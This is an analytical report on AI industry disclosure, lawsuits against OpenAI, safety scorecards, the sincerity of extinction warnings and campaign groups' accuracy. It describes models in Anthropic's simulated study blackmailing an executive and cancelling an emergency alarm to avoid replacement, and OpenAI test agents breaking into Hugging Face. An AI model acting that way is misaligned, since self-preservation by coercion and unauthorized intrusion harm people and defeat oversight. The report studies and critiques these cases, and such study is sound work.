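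General consumer law, by contrast, applies to what a company tells its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. Information is material if it is likely to affect their choices, which is similar to Fischhoff's test of content. Most states have similar laws. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading claims and the omission of information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

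None of these consumer laws requires a company to inform people as voters. A chatbot maker that never mentioned extinction would probably break none of them, but one that called its product safe while knowing of serious dangers to users could break them. Nine US states accuse OpenAI of doing the latter.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state also alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The state wants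 damages and an end to the practices. WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with suits in their own courts. Six of the eight had signed the August letter about Hugging Face. Instead of waiting for federal rules on AI, the eight states used consumer protection law, as states had already done against social media companies (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Platformer's newsletter article *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

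The complaints are mostly about everyday harms. The states say that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking the chatbot is adequately tested for safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also cite the summer's break-ins, and that Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". That phrase is out of place in a consumer case. The break-ins are better evidence of whether OpenAI tests its models carefully.

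OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

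No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. To prove deception, the states will need to show what OpenAI told its users, and a vague assurance of safety is harder to challenge than a specific one. OpenAI may reply that it disclosed ChatGPT's weaknesses in its system cards. US regulators have long held that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and a long technical document on another web page is even easier to miss.

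According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the eight states want fines and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. A victory for the states would not necessarily make the public better informed, because OpenAI could obey such an order by making fewer claims.

### Two scorecards

Two groups regularly grade the companies. The first, a team of academics centred on Stanford University, publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It awards a point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company discloses, such as where its training data came from. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was released in December. Companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and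 the effects of that use.

Part of the fall may come from stricter marking. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the team revised its list of indicators in 2025 for the first time, so the years are not strictly comparable. Comparisons between companies in the same year are more reliable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that four companies that sell mainly to other businesses are much more open than the other nine, scoring about five times as many points on average for disclosing how they build their models. Companies may tell consumers less because someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot cannot hold up a contract until they get answers, as a business customer can.

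The second scorecard is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, reviewers grade nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, using public data and the companies' own answers. The institute then averages the grades on a scale like that of American colleges, where an A is worth 4 points. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The makers of Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

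These grades measure safety practices more than public information, and they don't certify that any product is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Axios reported the results on 7 July, and four days later agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known this would happen, but their grade shows how little an outsider can tell from the documents a company chooses to publish.

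### Do AI companies disclose more than other industries?

The companies can fairly claim to publish more about the dangers of their products than most industries do. OpenAI published embarrassing extracts from its agents' reasoning, and Anthropic said publicly that its own explanation had been wrong. Both let outsiders examine what had happened. Tobacco companies, by contrast, hid for decades what they knew about cancer.

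The length of a risk section is weak evidence of candour, although Anthropic's filing seems to support the claim. Its risk section runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, a rival that also develops AI, and is four and a half times as long as the one in Meta's filing when that company went public. But Mills's comparison also includes Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Its risk section is 50,400 words long, nearly three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, even though quantum computers aren't generally seen as an extinction risk.

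The claim is also truer of some AI companies than of others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's openness about their incidents isn't representative of an industry in which the average transparency score is 40 out of 100. Even the more open companies decide most of what becomes public. OpenAI did not disclose the instructions it had given its agents, and an outside researcher found signs that the agents had already probed Hugging Face in May.

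AI companies disclose more than the makers of most consumer products, but they compare less well with industries whose accidents can kill many people at once. An American airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a crash immediately. The board's investigators then decide which weeks, records and decisions to examine, and they publish what they find. Operators of nuclear power stations must report unusual events to a regulator, which posts most of the reports on its website. The public has much less assurance of learning about an AI company's accidents than about a plane crash.

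## Are company warnings of catastrophe sincere or a way to sell?

In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that its technology could threaten humanity. In November investors bought its shares at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Many critics think the warning is part of the sales pitch. Most people who give such warnings appear to mean them, but some warnings also help the companies that give them. Warnings about hacking and lost jobs probably help more than warnings about extinction.

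### The case that danger sells

A product that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay for powerful technology. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also serve as a pitch for the technology.

The suspicion that such warnings help sell AI is older than the recent alarm. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. He was mainly accusing academics and journalists, who in his view did the companies' advertising for them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also scorn "doomers" in *The AI Con*. *What to Fear with AI* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, says they see doomers as the flip side of the industry's boosters. The blogger only partly agrees,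 because the industry's stated plans to replace workers are alarming even if nobody ever builds a sentient machine.

*AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, gives two examples of company warnings. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, then released it anyway, and the main result was more curiosity about OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and let only selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, use it. The column also cites research dating back to the 1940s that found admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to sceptics. A chief executive who admits that AI could go terribly wrong may be easier to believe when he says it will cure diseases.

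Fear of AI may also lead to rules that suit large companies. An essay from the venture capital firm a16z compares the debate to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. On this view, AI companies that ask for regulation are the bootleggers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation, control what it looked like and so prevent competition.

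### The case that it doesn't

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman with a microwave that cooks perfectly but also paralyses the whole family. There is a 2 to 25% chance that microwaves like it will destroy the human race. Smith would respond to this pitch by showing the salesman out and calling the FBI.

He took the percentages from the industry's own leaders. Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and more recently called it "big enough to take seriously". Dario Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction, and on one occasion said 10%. Elon Musk puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*

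Smith gives two reasons why people who believe these figures might still build the technology. They may expect someone else to build it if they don't, or they may hope that AI will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Anthropic has long given a version of the first reason, so its decision to build AI does not prove that its leaders are pretending to be afraid.

### The warnings of September 2026

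Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. AI developers, he wrote, sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

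Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he also described the risk from existing models as "low". Headlines about the 10% could easily lead readers to think he meant current chatbots.

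On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
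- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

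Altman agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. He also told Fortune that this was an "ill-advised moment" to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI would not do so in 2026. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow down, and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding abilities would be a much weaker commitment than Amodei had asked for.

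Others questioned Amodei's motives, The Indian Express reports in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The investor David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by any other name". In China, the Global Times saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

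### Who had money at stake

When markets opened on Monday 14 September, AI shares fell around the world. The Los Angeles Times reported that the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3%, Intel 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 11%. Musk's SpaceX was down 2.5% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. Investors evidently expected a slowdown to cost the industry money. Anthropic had not yet gone public, so there was no share price from which to judge whether investors expected it to lose or gain.

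| Who | Financial interest | How the alarm affected it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Kept OpenAI shares; gave up Anthropic shares he would have received two months later | Probably lowered the value of the shares he kept | Mills |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic was preparing to go public | A slowdown could cost it sales; new rules could burden its competitors more | Karpf |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI was considering going public | OpenAI ruled this out for 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
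| Elon Musk | SpaceX develops AI, and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres | SpaceX shares fell | The Straits Times |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Nvidia sells AI chips | Nvidia shares fell | Los Angeles Times |

Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after four months, and staff must stay for six before they receive any shares. He was less impressive in November, when a Stanford professor asked him why he had kept his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". But the falls on 14 September suggest that fear doesn't raise the value of AI companies. If so, an OpenAI shareholder who accuses OpenAI of recklessness is probably working against his own interest.

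In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) points out that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon, so his publicity was not entirely spontaneous. This is weak evidence about his motives, because people with a sincere message hire publicists too.

Altman's decision may have been only a small sacrifice for OpenAI. A month earlier, its chief financial officer had told staff that the company might go public as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. OpenAI had also stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. This is better evidence of concern, because a pause of that length is a real setback in a race between companies.

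The accusers also had financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if development continues at full speed, Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticised, and a16z's founders have given $50 million to a super PAC that opposes strict AI laws. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning about AI, it would also discredit these reassurances.

### Testing the two explanations

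If companies had invented the warnings to sell AI, we would expect the warnings to have begun when there was something to sell, insiders to be calmer in private and after leaving, and the industry to pay to spread the fear. If the warnings are sincere, we would expect them to predate the products, and people to repeat them when they have nothing to gain.

The warnings are much older than the products. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom' Fears*. A year later he told The New Yorker that he was stockpiling guns, gold and gas masks, partly in case AI attacked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed. So nobody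 made up the warnings to sell chatbots. The companies may still have kept repeating them because they proved useful, for instance in attracting researchers who cared about safety.

Insiders' private views are harder to check. Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and that he had heard the same people express fear privately, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He later told the BBC that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at property in the countryside, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Both accounts come from Coxon alone, and he wants to persuade people.

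Amodei's published writing gives his account some support. In January 2026 he warned against "doomerism" and against calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the message was to take the danger seriously but not too seriously. Someone using fear to sell a product would have little reason to tone down the warnings, unless he wanted the product to seem dangerous enough to impress people but safe enough to buy.

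Former employees keep warning of catastrophe after they leave, but those who leave because they find the fears silly rarely make the news. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, is publicly sceptical of extinction forecasts. The departures therefore show that some insiders are sincerely afraid, but not how many.

Anthropic's share prospectus is a more direct test, because its purpose was to attract investors. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk repeatedly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it mentions the subject only briefly and plays down the danger, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. They may disagree because a few mentions of human extinction are a lot for a prospectus but very little to someone who thinks extinction is likely. Anthropic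 discussed the danger mainly where the law required it to list risks. If talk of extinction attracted investors, one would expect it to feature prominently in the case for buying the shares.

The industry's political spending also counts against the marketing explanation, at least for the industry as a whole. Leading the Future's sister group paid a vendor that ran accounts mocking "doomers", which would make little sense if fear were good for business. Obsolete adds that if the industry could buy the attention that Coxon's post received, it would have a much better image. But Anthropic has put $20 million into a group that campaigns for regulation, so this argument doesn't rule out a marketing motive for Anthropic.

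It is unclear whether the warnings helped or hurt the companies' brands, because nobody seems to have measured their effect separately. Most Americans distrust AI companies' leaders, but they have many reasons besides talk of extinction. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion in November, so the warnings did not scare investors away. But its revenue also grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, which explains the rise at least as well as the warnings do.

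The marketing charge is more convincing for some warnings than for others. When Anthropic says that Mythos can find unknown flaws in operating systems, it is also describing something that a company's security department would pay for. Jensen Huang of Nvidia accused AI companies of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. When Amodei warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he is also telling employers that AI could cut their wage bill. Warnings of extinction don't describe anything a customer would want to buy. They can only suggest that a product is powerful, and companies have many less frightening ways to do that.

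### Sincere people with something to gain

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that warnings can be both sincere and self-interested. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Karpf doubts that these evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices may hope for a much better-paid job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

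Anthropic's record shows how commercial pressure can affect people who may be sincere. In 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, the company promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it was worth $380 billion. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that a promise by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts his reasoning and finds it more worrying than a lie would have been.

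The prospectus creates a similar tension. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless its models help build their successors. Yet in September Amodei had written that companies must pursue this process "very carefully, if at all". This behavior is consistent with hypocrisy, but also with sincere fear and a belief that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse.

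Self-interest probably influences which solutions companies propose more than it influences whether they see a danger. Someone who fears AI could support many policies, including strict liability, a pause or a ban, and Amodei chose one under which Anthropic can keep selling its models. Voters therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of the companies' proposals than of their warnings.

### Whether the warnings are true

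Whether a company is sincere in warning of catastrophe doesn't settle whether the warning is correct. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan urges readers who dislike the people running AI companies to judge their arguments on the merits anyway. A roofer who says the roof leaks stands to profit from the repair, but the homeowner can check the ceiling to see whether he is right.

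Motives do affect how much a warning should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a woman puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks company leaders are twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real than when it is not, hearing one should raise her odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If she thinks they would give the same warning either way because it sells, she should stay at 5%. Her estimate should fall only if she thinks companies are less likely to give a warning when the danger is real than when it is not.

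If the motive were purely commercial, the warnings would therefore be worthless as evidence, but AI would be no safer. The woman would have to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on what executives believe, such as the records of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

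## What do campaign groups tell the public, and is it accurate?

Campaign groups warn that companies are racing to build machines nobody knows how to control, and most of these groups want governments to slow or stop the race. Serious experts share the central worry, but some groups make experts sound more united than they are. One of the movement's most popular videos drew viewers with a title about an attempted murder that took place only in a simulation.

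### The main campaigns

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors who feared AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade officials, universities and other elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Efforts to reach the general public are much newer, and the groups involved have chosen quite different messages.

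In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign built around work and family. It said it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, quotes advertisements that praise "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and say that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work. One of the campaign's speakers is Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The launch announcement doesn't mention extinction. The budget is large for a campaign group, but Google spent nearly 24 times as much on American television advertising in 2025.

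In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the actor Stephen Fry and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The institute's campaign site is linked to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles signed by 908 people and 313 organisations. The declaration repeats the demand for a ban and makes many others about children, jobs, privacy and company liability.

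ControlAI, a British non-profit, leads its message with the risk of human extinction from AI. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, it asks visitors to contact their representatives and support a prohibition on superintelligence. The group says it has also briefed more than 400 politicians since November 2024.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The documentary *The AI Doc* brought similar fears to cinemas in 2026. Its trailer has 5.8 million views on YouTube, but that figure doesn't show how many people went on to see the film.

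Marches reach far fewer people directly. About 20 people joined a London protest in May 2024 by PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of more powerful models, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that a February 2026 march held jointly with a new group, Pull the Plug, had about 300 people at its peak. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) puts turnout for PauseAI UK's march on 21 November at roughly 1,000, though Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds". One marcher, a 33-year-old called Chris, told the news agency Anadolu that superintelligence might arrive within one or two years and could extinguish human life, though he admitted that this sounded "incredibly science fiction".

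In San Francisco the crowds have not grown in the same way. Stop The AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, drew about 400 people to a protest in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), or just over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI, the Greek news site Enikos reported. In July the group wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did, but by November it wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence.

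The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning of 2023, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had at least 80 signatories at its launch, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026), and more than 1,000 six days later, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

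| Campaign | Main message | Known reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect What's Human | AI threatens jobs, children and families, so regulate it | Advertising in five states at first | Hardin |
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | AI could escape control and kill people | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two videos | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| *The AI Doc* | Superhuman AI may threaten humanity | 5.8 million views of the trailer | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
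| PauseAI UK's march, 21 November 2026 | Pause the most advanced AI | About 1,000 marchers | ETV Bharat |
| Stop The AI Race, San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | Ban superintelligence by treaty | About 150 protesters | Enikos |
| The statement on Anthropic | Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved | Over 1,000 signatories | Hiscott and Hendrycks |

Video views and march attendance are not directly comparable, since a view can last only ten seconds and a march takes up much of a Saturday. But the largest audiences by far are online, and much of the movement's money is now spent there.

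### Paying creators

ControlAI had a strong reason to pay other people to make its videos, because two of these together got more than 400 times as many views as its whole YouTube channel. The channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science programme, got 1.8 million.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media scheme on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and a woman who used to make videos about novels. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or catastrophe. Mox, a San Francisco events space, advertised a three-month version for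 20 people as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

The phrase refers to how cheap online attention is. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch tried to work out what AI safety videos achieve per dollar, in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*. (GiveWell is an organisation that compares charities.) He started with the minutes people spend watching and multiplied them by three judgements of quality:

adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

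"Audience" is how influential the viewers are. "Fidelity" is how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. "Alignment" is how close the message is to what the funder wants to spread. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl slot that costs $8 million and is seen by 120 million people gives about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, excluding production costs.

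The results are rough. One creator objected that the figures for his short videos were wrong by a factor of ten, and calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of Abramovitch's 18. Abramovitch accepted that he had probably made mistakes but defended his way of counting costs, which included unpaid time.

A bigger problem for the public is that none of the formula's terms measures whether the video is true. A funder could mark down a misleading video under "fidelity", but the formula doesn't require it. Suppose a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 viewer-minutes. If a more frightening title brings in 10 million views, the total rises to 40 million, and the video looks a hundred times more cost-effective even if the title is false.

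Viewers also need to know who paid. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion in a video and then shows a brief label, but the label doesn't name the payer. This rule suits a sponsored episode better than a grant or fellowship, which may support a creator for months without paying for any particular video. A viewer could watch one of the Berkeley fellows for two months without knowing why AI had become the main subject. No one seems to have counted how many of these creators name their funders. Naming the funder in each video's description would fix the disclosure problem, as it would for the Build American AI influencers.

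Not every paid creator is convinced by the campaign's message. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with critics of AI hype and a co-author of MIRI's book. Viewers probably get a fairer picture from his whole channel than from the sponsored episode he presented, which doesn't show how doubtful he was.

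### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Drew Spartz makes videos about AI danger for his YouTube channel, Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. One video, about an experiment by Anthropic, flopped at first. Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper.

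Anthropic's paper *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated business. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the researchers gave each model the role of the firm's email agent and a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. The model could read the firm's emails and send its own. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

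Nobody instructed the model to threaten him, but the researchers had ruled out the alternatives. They told the models, for example, that the people in charge were unavailable and would not change their minds. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4 sent a blackmail email in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A run counted only if another model judged the reply to be blackmail and an automatic check of the addresses and wording confirmed it. The non-profit CivAI later built a live demonstration of the same dilemma, *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, and says it confirms the result.

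The "murder" comes from a second scenario in the same paper. *Claude is HAL*, a blog post about the research, compares this scenario to the film *2001*. The executive is trapped in a server room and will die without help. An automatic alarm goes to the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. Most of the models would cancel it when he was about to replace them and his plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation was contrived.

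"Murder" is a defensible word for what the models did inside the story, because a person who cancelled a rescue so that a colleague would die might well face that charge. But the title should have included "in a simulation", because no employee existed and nobody was in danger. The video's first lines make the omission worse by telling viewers that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee" (transcript in Playing in the World Game, *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation*, 2025).

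The earlier title was only somewhat more accurate. It appears in *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, a list of references for what appears to be the same video. That title also leaves out the simulation, and the victim was an invented executive rather than a researcher. But it does describe the paper's main finding, which the researchers tested in many variations, whereas the server room scenario was a more extreme addition.

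The opening also claims that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. They gave no such instruction, and the list of references cites the pages of Anthropic's appendix that describe the neutral prompts. But the researchers wrote the affair into the emails and removed the alternatives. Anthropic reported that models "consistently chose harm over failure" when those were the only choices, but preferred ethical methods when these were available. At the time, the company knew of no such harm outside a test. Viewers who aren't told this will think chatbots turn to crime far more readily than the experiment showed.

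Dismissing the result as play-acting would be just as wrong. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. What a model writes does not reliably predict how it will act, but these results do not support the idea that models misbehave only because they recognize they are being tested.

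Someone watching the whole video might pick up much of this. But Spartz told Abramovitch that viewers watch 30 to 35% of each of his videos on average, and many more people see a title than click on it. The title "AI let a man die to avoid being replaced, in a simulation" would have been accurate and still alarming, though we can't know whether it would have reached 10 million views. By the summer of 2026, campaigners could cite real incidents instead of the server room simulation, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into real companies' systems.

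### Checking the groups' main claims

ControlAI's website opens with the words "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The most likely source is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* quotes in full. The statement names the two dangers together as global priorities, which is a judgement about how much attention they deserve. The signatories did not say that the risks are equally large, and someone who thought nuclear war was ten times more likely could still have signed.

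"Top experts" is also an accurate description of the signatories, but it misleadingly implies that the field agrees with them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, wrote in 2023 that the most common reaction among AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". A slightly longer but more accurate version would be: "Some top experts say AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this should be a global priority."

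Journalists can make the opposite mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but it cites no survey. Researchers in the large 2023 survey gave a median 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The Inquirer's sentence may be literally correct, since a 5% chance at some unspecified date is hardly "imminent danger". But a reader would take it to mean that most experts dismiss the risk, which the survey does not show.

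ControlAI's claim that superintelligence "could arrive before 2030" is easier to defend. In the same survey, the researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. AI has since advanced much faster than many of them expected. However, ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any company or nation, a more demanding standard that the survey did not cover. "Could" is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean "probably will".

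The group's third claim, that no method exists to control such a system, is the best supported. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent AI, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger conceded in September 2026 that his company had no plan yet for aligning one. The claim can still be true if a sceptic is right that nobody has a method for controlling a machine that doesn't exist and that researchers may find one while building it, because those points are about what to do next.

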